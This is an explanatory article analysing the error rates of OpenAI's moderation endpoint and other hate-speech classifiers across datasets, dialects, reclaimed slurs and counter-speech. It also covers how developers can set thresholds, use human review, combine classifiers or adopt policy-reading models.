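On HateXplain, the words that contributed most to OpenAI's model wrongly flagging harmless posts included "traitor", "jews" and two spellings of a racial slur. On ToxiGen, "lucky", "health" and "natural" were among the words that contributed most to the model missing hateful texts. The model could therefore miss a stereotype expressed in friendly words. These lists come only from misjudged texts, so they don't show how often the model misjudged texts containing "jews" or "lucky".

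Two of the researchers then read 928 false positives and 1,086 misses from the five services and assigned each a likely reason, with the Shapley values as a guide. For the false positives they found:

| Reason for the false positive | OpenAI | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 15% | 20% | 18% | 27% | 6% |
| Slur in a harmless context | 13% | 16% | 5% | 16% | 23% |
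| Description of a hateful topic | 12% | 16% | 35% | 9% | 16% |
| Reclaimed term | 10% | 6% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Dialect | 7% | 7% | 1% | 6% | 5% |
| Counter-speech | 6% | 9% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
| Abuse of an unprotected target | 5% | 4% | 2% | 9% | 2% |
| Profanity | 3% | 2% | 4% | 3% | 6% |
| Negation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Coder unsure | 13% | 10% | 17% | 9% | 11% |
| Coder judged the text hateful | 10% | 3% | 3% | 2% | 13% |

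Of the hateful comments OpenAI's endpoint missed, 19% were implicit hate and 15% resembled neutral descriptions. Another 12% referred to the target by a paraphrase or an unfamiliar name, and 6% contained positive words that seem to have caused the error. Misspellings accounted for only 2%.

### Why these are not error rates

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services tend to over-moderate dialect, reclaimed slurs and counter-speech. The table shows that such errors happen, but each figure is a share of a service's mistakes, so it doesn't show how likely the service is to flag a harmless post in dialect.

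For example, suppose a service wrongly flags 1,000 of 10,000 harmless posts, and 70 of the 1,000 are in dialect. Dialect then accounts for 7% of the false positives, as it did for OpenAI. If the 10,000 posts include 140 in dialect, the service has flagged half of those 140, five times its overall rate of 10%. If they include 1,400, it has flagged 5% of them, half its overall rate. The audit doesn't report how many harmless posts in the two datasets were in dialect, so OpenAI's rate for dialect could be higher or lower than its overall rate.

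The same problem affects comparisons between services. Dialect accounts for only 1% of Google's false positives, but Google flagged 77% of the harmless posts in HateXplain, so it may have flagged most of the posts in dialect too.

The number of errors in the sample doesn't measure how often each system misses hate, either. OpenAI's endpoint accounted for 312 of the 1,086 misses and Perspective for only 147, although Perspective missed a larger share of the hateful texts in both datasets.

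### Some of the errors are in the labels

The coders judged that 10% of OpenAI's false positives were hateful and 12% of its misses were not. They were unsure about another 13% of the false positives and 18% of the misses. If the 10% also holds for HateXplain alone, correcting those labels would lower OpenAI's false positive rate there from 41% to about 39%, which is still very high. A similar correction would lower its miss rate from 8.9% to about 7.9%.

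This correction is one-sided because the coders reread only the texts that a service seemed to get wrong. If a dataset labels a harmless post as hateful and the service flags it, the test counts the flag as correct and nobody rechecks it. The true error rates could therefore be higher than the published ones.

The coders' judgments are uncertain too. After two rounds of practice and discussion, they independently coded another tenth of the sample. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.61 for false positives and 0.59 for misses. Kappa is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. These figures leave out any text that one coder marked as unsure, so agreement on the full set was probably lower. Only one person coded each text in the remaining 70% of the sample. A difference of a few points between two rows or two services may therefore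 not reflect a real difference.

Other datasets have similar problems. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected supposedly harmless examples, mostly from an existing dataset, for *HateModerate*, a test based on Facebook's 41 rules about hate speech. They removed the roughly 3.6% that turned out to be hateful, but researchers who reuse a dataset without checking it would count a correct flag on such a text as a false alarm.

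### Direct tests on Singlish

*LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) tested the endpoint on Singlish. Most English speakers wouldn't understand some Singlish insults. For instance, "Ceca", the abbreviation of a trade agreement between Singapore and India, has become a slur for Indian nationals.

The researchers, who work at GovTech, collected 138,000 comments from Reddit and the Singaporean forum HardwareZone. Half came from threads that were likely to contain harmful comments. Three language models labelled the comments, and the researchers used only those on which all three agreed for the overall safe-or-unsafe test. They then compared their own classifier, LionGuard, with three existing systems:

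| AUPRC on Singlish | Any harm | Hateful | Harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard | 0.819 | 0.480 | 0.413 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.675 | 0.228 | 0.081 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.212 | 0.126 |
| Llama Guard | 0.459 | 0.190 | No category |

The endpoint, then text-only, was the best of the three existing systems at recognising harm in general. Only about 6% to 8% of the comments were unsafe, so guessing would score below 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the endpoint had a precision of 74% and a recall of 56%. With so few unsafe comments, these figures imply it wrongly flagged only 1% to 2% of the harmless ones.

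That is the opposite of the pattern Sap and Davidson found. The older endpoint doesn't seem to have treated Singlish itself as a sign of harm, but it missed 44% of the harmful comments. In the examples the researchers examined, all three existing systems seemed to do better with offensive words in ordinary English, such as "scum", than with offensive local slang.

Slang may not explain all the misses, though. Nearly nine in ten of the unsafe comments were labelled "toxic", which covers rudeness and profanity, and OpenAI has no such category. LionGuard was also trained on comments labelled in the same way as the test comments. The study didn't include the same comments in standard English, so it can't show how much the dialect itself lowered the endpoint's score.

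The labels are uncertain here as well. A group of 95 people who understood Singlish labelled a sample of 11,997 comments, with three people labelling each one. All three agreed on whether a comment was safe only 53% of the time. When the people all agreed and the language models all agreed, the people's labels matched the models' on 94% of comments. The labels for clear cases were therefore probably right, but the researchers left out comments on which the language models disagreed, which removed many of the hardest ones.

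Tan and colleagues later tested omni-moderation on three sets of Singlish texts. Its F1 scores were 64.0%, 77.3% and 89.6%, compared with 88.1%, 99.7% and 98.8% for their own LionGuard 2. The 64.0% was on the original Singlish versions of the texts that Chua and colleagues translated. Omni-moderation scored slightly higher on the Chinese and Malay translations, between 66% and 70%, even though Singlish is based on English. This may be because translation replaced some of the slang with plainer words.

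Omni-moderation's F1 score on the Singlish texts fell from 64.0% to 52.2% when the team added random misspellings, punctuation and capitalization changes, while LionGuard 2's fell by only 1.5 points. Markov and colleagues had already found that OpenAI's original model handled misspellings badly. People often spell dialect informally, so some errors that seem to be caused by dialect may be caused by spelling.

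These results provide little evidence about African American English, which borrows less from other languages. The worry there is different, that a classifier will mistake harmless speech for abuse. This would be fairly easy to test directly. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) used a model built from 60 million tweets to estimate the probability that a tweet is in African American English. A researcher could use the same model to sort harmless tweets by dialect, send them to the endpoint and compare the false positive rates. People who know the dialect would have to label the tweets, or the test could repeat the bias that Sap's team found among annotators.

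### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed terms account for 10% of OpenAI's false positives in the audit, a larger share than for any other service. But the coders had a separate category for slurs in other harmless contexts, and they had to guess who wrote a post to choose between the two. Together the two categories make up 23% of the false positives for OpenAI and Perspective, 22% for Amazon and 20% for Microsoft. OpenAI's higher share of reclaimed terms may therefore reflect how the coders sorted the posts.

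Other studies measured the error rate on reclaimed slurs, but not for OpenAI's endpoint. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of short test sentences, predates the endpoint. As Sabadin and colleagues report, it contains pairs such as "We fought hard for queer rights" and a hostile sentence with the same word. The four models tested, including Perspective, correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. They classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, so rude words alone didn't cause the errors.

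Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) used more natural sentences in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*. They took 109 tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and made versions of each with different LGBTQ+ slurs in place of the original slur. Six gender-queer annotators, meaning people whose gender falls outside social norms, judged these versions. The team then tested Perspective, Detoxify (an open classifier) and three general-purpose language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which is separate from the moderation endpoint.

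In 464 of the texts, wording such as "us" made it clear that the writer belonged to the group. Only 8% of Perspective's flags on these texts were correct. The published figures imply that only about 15 of the 464 were harmful, so even a good classifier would have had low precision. Perspective seems to have wrongly flagged nearly a fifth of the harmless texts, and GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged more than half of them.

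Even these rates may be too high for ordinary posts with reclaimed slurs, because the team selected tweets that Detoxify scored as highly toxic. Perspective may make many of the same mistakes, since Detoxify was trained on data released by Perspective's developer.

None of these numbers can substitute for results from the endpoint itself. Omni-moderation may flag fewer reclaimed slurs, since it gives low scores to template sentences that contain slurs but express praise. Nobody knows whether that holds for real posts.

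### Replies that quote hate

OpenAI's original labelling rules allowed quoting hateful statements to comment on them, so by the company's own standard the endpoint is wrong to flag counter-speech that quotes hate.

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) explains the difficulty with the philosophical distinction between use and mention. Someone who calls Jews greedy uses the stereotype, while someone who replies that this charge comes from medieval prejudice only mentions it. The two texts can share several words in a row, and people online often leave out the quotation marks that would distinguish them.

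The team tested Perspective, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on expert-written replies to hate, but didn't test OpenAI's moderation endpoint. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the replies, compared with 11% for GPT-3.5 and 9% for GPT-4. The margins of error were about 5 to 8 points, so the gap between the two GPT models may be due to chance. Perspective also missed 37% of the hateful statements, so raising its threshold to protect counter-speech would have let through even more hate.

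Zheng and colleagues tested models on harmless examples that closely resembled hateful ones, including counter-speech, supportive statements and insults to unprotected groups. Decisions by a text-only version of OpenAI's model matched Facebook's rules better than those of Perspective and two open models. The other models generally had high failure rates on the harmless examples, but OpenAI's did not. This is encouraging, but the overall result mixes counter-speech with easier cases. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, counter-speech also made up a slightly smaller share of false positives for OpenAI than for the other services, although a share of errors is weak evidence of how well a service handles counter-speech.

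### The same words from different people

Better training can't fix all of these errors, because whether a text is harmful can depend on who wrote it, and the text sometimes doesn't show that. Dorn and colleagues asked their annotators to judge each text twice, and they considered 15.5% of the texts harmful if a member of the targeted group had written them and 82.4% if an outsider had.

This limits any classifier that sees only the text. The correct verdict depends on the author for at least 66.9% of these texts (82.4% minus 15.5%). The classifier has to give each of those texts the same verdict whoever posts it, so it is wrong for either insiders or outsiders. If both groups posted all the texts equally often, its error rate would be at least 33%, however well it understood the language.

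In practice, the limit is lower when most authors are insiders, as on a forum for transgender people, or when the wording reveals who is speaking. It applies only to texts like these, which all contain slurs. But the annotators found the texts harder to judge when they assumed an outsider had written them, agreeing on 70%, compared with 83% when they assumed an insider had.

The relationship between the writer and the reader can matter as much as the writer's identity. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a message that contains no abusive words but asks a 13-year-old not to tell their mother about "our chats". It could come from an older sibling planning a surprise present or from an adult stranger.

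Information about the speaker helps only if the model can use it. When Dorn and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that the speaker belonged to the targeted group and showed it worked examples, the share of its flags that were correct rose from 18% to only 31%.

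## What can a developer do about the errors?

A developer can reduce the endpoint's errors by choosing thresholds, sending uncertain cases to human reviewers or adding a second model. Each has drawbacks, and none reliably fixes the errors that many systems share, such as flagging reclaimed slurs. Models given a written policy catch more harmful chatbot content than the endpoint, mainly because they cover more kinds of harm.

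### Setting your own thresholds

A developer can ignore OpenAI's flag and set a threshold for each category. A crime fiction site, for example, could raise its threshold for violence and keep a low one for self-harm instructions.

Suppose that five harmful comments get harassment scores of 0.92, 0.71, 0.44, 0.28 and 0.06, and eight harmless ones get 0.55, 0.31, 0.18, 0.09, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01:

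| Threshold | Harmful comments caught | Harmful comments missed | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

Each step down in the threshold catches one more harmful comment and adds one or two false alarms, but it doesn't change how the comments rank. One harmful comment scores 0.06, below four of the harmless ones, so any threshold that catches it also flags those four. Rescaling the scores without changing their order wouldn't help either.

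The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If the scores were accurate probabilities, the cheapest rule would be to flag everything above

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.1. Because OpenAI calibrated omni-moderation's scores, this rule is a reasonable starting point, but a site where harm is rarer than in the calibration data needs a higher threshold. If 10% of the calibration texts were harmful and only 1% of the site's texts are, a text on that site that scores 0.3 has about a 4% chance of being harmful. Flagging texts with at least a 10% chance would require a threshold of 0.55. This assumes that the two sets of texts differ only in how common harm is. A safer method is to label a sample of the site's own texts in each range of scores and count how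 many are harmful.

Hartmann and colleagues asked providers for better guidance on thresholds and more openness about their services' limitations. In its current guide, OpenAI suggests using the flag for a first decision and the scores for logging, routing and human review. OpenAI doesn't recommend thresholds or give error rates in the guide, so developers have to choose thresholds and measure the error rates themselves.

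Developers also need to check the results for different groups. Achara and Chhabra found that changing the threshold could make a service more or less fair, and the tuned thresholds in the HateBench replication worked badly for texts about gay people.

### Rewording and changes of model

Achara and Chhabra also found that rewording a text often changed the verdicts of all four services they tested, and changed OpenAI's most often. A developer's own test should therefore include several versions of the same message, some with misspellings.

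The current model seems less likely to change its verdict when it receives exactly the same text again. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 moderation systems and repeated its main tests five times, using 100 harmful prompts for each of 11 kinds of harm. Omni-moderation's average detection rate was a whole-number percentage for eight of the 11 kinds, as it would be if the verdicts were identical in every run.

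Changing models is a bigger risk, because a threshold suits only the scores the developer chose it for. When OpenAI moved to calibrated scores in 2024, a score of 0.3 no longer meant the same thing. Developers can stay on one version of omni-moderation by using its dated name, but the problem returns when they change models.

The developer should therefore keep a set of labelled texts and repeat the test before switching models. A random sample may contain too few harmful texts to measure recall precisely. At the 3.4% rate in OpenAI's 2022 sample of customer text, 1,000 random messages would include about 34 harmful ones, and a measured recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Adding high-scoring texts provides more harmful examples, but the set also needs low-scoring texts because those include the harmful texts the model misses.

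Comparing two models takes less work. If they disagree on 150 of 10,000 saved messages, people need to label only those 150 to find out which model makes fewer mistakes. The other 9,850 can't affect the comparison, although they may contain errors that both models make.

### Human review

Hartmann and colleagues describe three ways to use a classifier's scores. A moderator can make every decision with the score as a guide, people can review only the texts close to the threshold, or software can decide alone. Jigsaw discouraged using Perspective for fully automated decisions. A site can also limit the damage from a false alarm by holding a post temporarily or adding a warning instead of deleting it.

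To see how much work this involves, suppose a service receives 100,000 messages a day and 2% are harmful. In the test by Waibl and colleagues, omni-moderation caught 74.1% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless ones. At those rates, the daily results would be:

| | Messages |
|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 1,482 |
| Harmless, flagged | 2,254 |
| Harmful, missed | 518 |

If each check took 30 seconds, reviewing the 3,736 flagged messages would take about 31 hours of work a day. The reviewers could correct the 2,254 false alarms, but they would never see the 518 misses. A lower threshold would send them some of those misses, along with more harmless messages.

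Human reviewers can look at the rest of a discussion and sometimes at who is speaking, which matters for reclaimed slurs. But they have biases too, and the work can harm them. Hartmann and colleagues cite research on outsourced moderators who earned as little as $1.80 an hour and had severe mental health problems.

Written explanations from a language model can also mislead reviewers. According to Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection*, a news report on a research survey, moderators were more likely to accept an incorrect explanation when it was fluently written. The report adds that a model's explanation may not match how it reached its decision. Reviewers could reduce this risk by making a first judgment before reading the explanation.

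Sending only uncertain cases to people saves time if the model's confidence predicts its mistakes well. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested this on two models, Jev and Laya, which can take written rules and return probabilities. Jev's confidence was useful for choosing cases to review in several of the tests, though it wasn't consistently calibrated. Laya's was less useful. They didn't test the endpoint, so a developer would have to check whether its errors cluster near the threshold.

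### Combining classifiers

A developer can also run two services and flag a text if either one flags it. This catches more harmful text but adds false alarms. Requiring both services to flag it has the opposite effect.

How much a second service helps depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. The next table uses the error rates that Hartmann and colleagues measured for OpenAI and Amazon on SBIC, a dataset of stereotypes and implied insults. The combined rates are calculations, because the published figures don't show how often the errors overlap.

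| Rule | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Amazon alone | 25.1% | 12.9% |
| Either flags, unrelated errors | 13.4% | 20.7% |
| Either flags, greatest possible overlap | 25.1% | 12.9% |
| Both flag, unrelated errors | 65.1% | 1.2% |

If the services' errors overlap as much as possible, the combination does no better than Amazon alone. The real result is probably between this and the case with the least overlap, since Hartmann and colleagues found that all five services missed implicit hate and wrongly flagged counter-speech and reclaimed slurs. A second service is least likely to help with those texts.

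Combining two moderation services helps most when they miss different kinds of harmful content. In the test by Waibl and colleagues, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety caught 90% of the hate speech but only 7% of the requests for help with cyberattacks. Omni-moderation caught 76% of the hate speech and 90% of the cyberattack requests. Flagging whatever either service flagged would catch at least 90% of both, with false alarms on at most 4% of the harmless prompts. The same pair would catch at most 59% of the requests that violate someone's privacy, because both services are weak there. Microsoft's figures come from a single run, so they are less certain.

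### Models that read a written policy

The endpoint's model is never given OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier has to infer the rules from thousands of labelled examples. With a model that takes a written policy as input, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, a gaming forum could write its own rule against discussing cheats and revise it the same day.

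OpenAI tested both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard, the general-purpose models behind them and Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which it based them:

| Model | F1, OpenAI's 2022 set | F1, ToxicChat | All policies correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 82.9% | 79.3% | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 82.9% | 79.9% | 43.6% |
| Safety Reasoner | 82.8% | 81.3% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning version) | 79.8% | 81.0% | 43.2% |
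| gpt-oss-120b | 80.4% | 76.7% | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7% | 75.9% | 32.1% |

The smaller safeguard model did as well as the larger one on both public datasets. The last column comes from a private test in which a model had to judge each text correctly under several policies at once. A model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies would score only about 48% on such a test if its errors were unrelated, so a score below 50% can still reflect high accuracy on each policy. OpenAI doesn't report how many policies it used.

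Waibl and colleagues, none of whom work for a seller of moderation systems, tested the endpoint alongside the smaller safeguard model. Their test had 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, plus 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless replies. The table also includes the system that caught the most harmful prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, in its strict setting:

| | Omni-moderation | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Qwen3Guard (8B) |
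|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught | 74.1% | 89.0% | 94.9% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmful replies caught | 69.9% | 90.2% | 95.8% |
| Harmless replies flagged | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Time per prompt | 0.34 s | 0.51 s | 0.19 s |
| Cost per 1,000 prompts | Free | About $0.08 | About $0.13 |

The researchers ran Qwen3Guard on rented hardware, so its time excludes the internet delay that the other two figures include. Processing prompts in batches cut its cost to less than a cent per 1,000.

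About three quarters of the safeguard model's lead over omni-moderation on prompts comes from three kinds of harm that OpenAI's taxonomy mostly leaves out:

| Kind of harm | Omni-moderation | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 38.0% | 90.7% |
| Privacy | 46.2% | 94.2% |
| Integrity and quality, such as taking credit for a colleague's work | 47.2% | 71.5% |
| Average of the other eight | 85.4% | 90.3% |

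On hate speech, omni-moderation caught 76.0% and the safeguard model 71.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This evidence gives a developer who only wants to block hate speech little reason to switch. Qwen3Guard, which has its own fixed list of categories, caught more than the safeguard model overall, so a model doesn't need to read a policy to be highly accurate. The main advantage of a model that does read one is that the developer can change the rules.

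The near-zero false alarm rates should be treated with some caution because the researchers left out borderline content. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested other safety models on real posts from the social network Bluesky, using Bluesky's own rules. Models designed to accept new policies still caught most harmful posts but flagged too many harmless ones. Models trained on a fixed set of categories were hard to adapt to Bluesky's rules.

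Writing a longer policy doesn't always help either. Waibl and colleagues gave four general-purpose models a one-line instruction to identify harmful prompts or a longer policy listing the kinds of harm in the test. Three of the four did better with the short instruction. GPT-5.2's accuracy, for example, was 93.9% with the short instruction and 89.8% with the longer policy. The fourth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did 10 points better with the longer policy. A developer therefore has to test a policy's wording as carefully as a threshold.

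Showing a model past decisions may help where written rules are vague. Mazzoni and Failla gave their two models, Jev and Laya, similar cases that people had already decided. Jev generally got better at choosing the right rule, but Laya often flagged more or fewer texts without getting better at telling which ones should be flagged.

OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguard models can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and that they may be too slow and expensive to run on everything a large platform receives. Specialised classifiers have beaten the endpoint in some tests, as LionGuard 2 did on Singlish, but someone has to collect and label the examples to train them.

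### Where the free endpoint still fits

OpenAI offers the endpoint free to help developers protect their users, and describes safety classifiers as one layer of protection among several. For a small site with no budget, it may be fairest to compare the endpoint with having no filter. The other free service in the test by Waibl and colleagues, Lakera Guard, caught 89.6% of harmful prompts but wrongly flagged 20.3% of harmless ones, about nine times omni-moderation's rate. Omni-moderation caught slightly more harmful prompts than Meta's Llama Guard 4, but fewer harmful replies.

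The endpoint can also serve as the first stage of a cascade, in which a fast model selects the texts that a slower one checks. OpenAI does this itself for subjects such as biology and self-harm, using models like those behind the endpoint to pick out relevant content for Safety Reasoner to review. In some recent launches, this kind of reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing power.

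The first stage of a cascade has to catch nearly all harmful prompts, because the second checks only what the first passes on. If omni-moderation passed on only the 74.1% of harmful prompts that it flagged, the system could catch no more than 74.1%. The developer would need to set a much lower threshold for the first stage. The savings may also be small. At the prices in the test, checking a million short prompts with the smaller safeguard model costs about $79, so a cascade makes more sense when the texts are long or the second stage uses an expensive model or human reviewers.

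### Do written policies reduce uneven treatment?

A written policy lets a developer add an exception for reclaimed slurs, but a model may not apply that exception well. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested several moderation systems and general-purpose models on 300 posts. Each post contained a slur for Black people, gay people or women, and at least five members of the relevant community had labelled the post.

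Omni-moderation often gave high hate and harassment scores to reclaimed uses, while many hostile posts with the slur for women got hate scores near zero. Changing the threshold can't fix both problems, because a higher threshold would miss more of the hostile posts and a lower one would flag more of the reclaimed uses. The study also attributes written explanations to omni-moderation, but the endpoint can't produce them, so only the study's findings about the scores are useful here.

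For Google's ShieldGemma, the researchers added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the average score fell for both kinds of post, by 0.13 for reclaimed ones and 0.06 for hostile ones. Chance and Chang concluded that the model had become more lenient without getting better at distinguishing the two. The larger fall for reclaimed posts might suggest a slight improvement, but it could also occur if the hostile posts' scores had started close to the maximum.

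Adding definitions of reclaimed and hostile use to the prompt helped GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 worse. The systems did worst on the slur reclaimed in Black communities, where nearly all of them agreed with the human labels no more often than they would by chance. With only 100 posts for each slur, small differences between systems may not be real.

The study didn't include gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI tested it on BBQ, which measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions, and both sizes of the model did better than the models they were built from. But BBQ doesn't measure how often they flag harmless posts about each group, and OpenAI's technical report doesn't give those figures.
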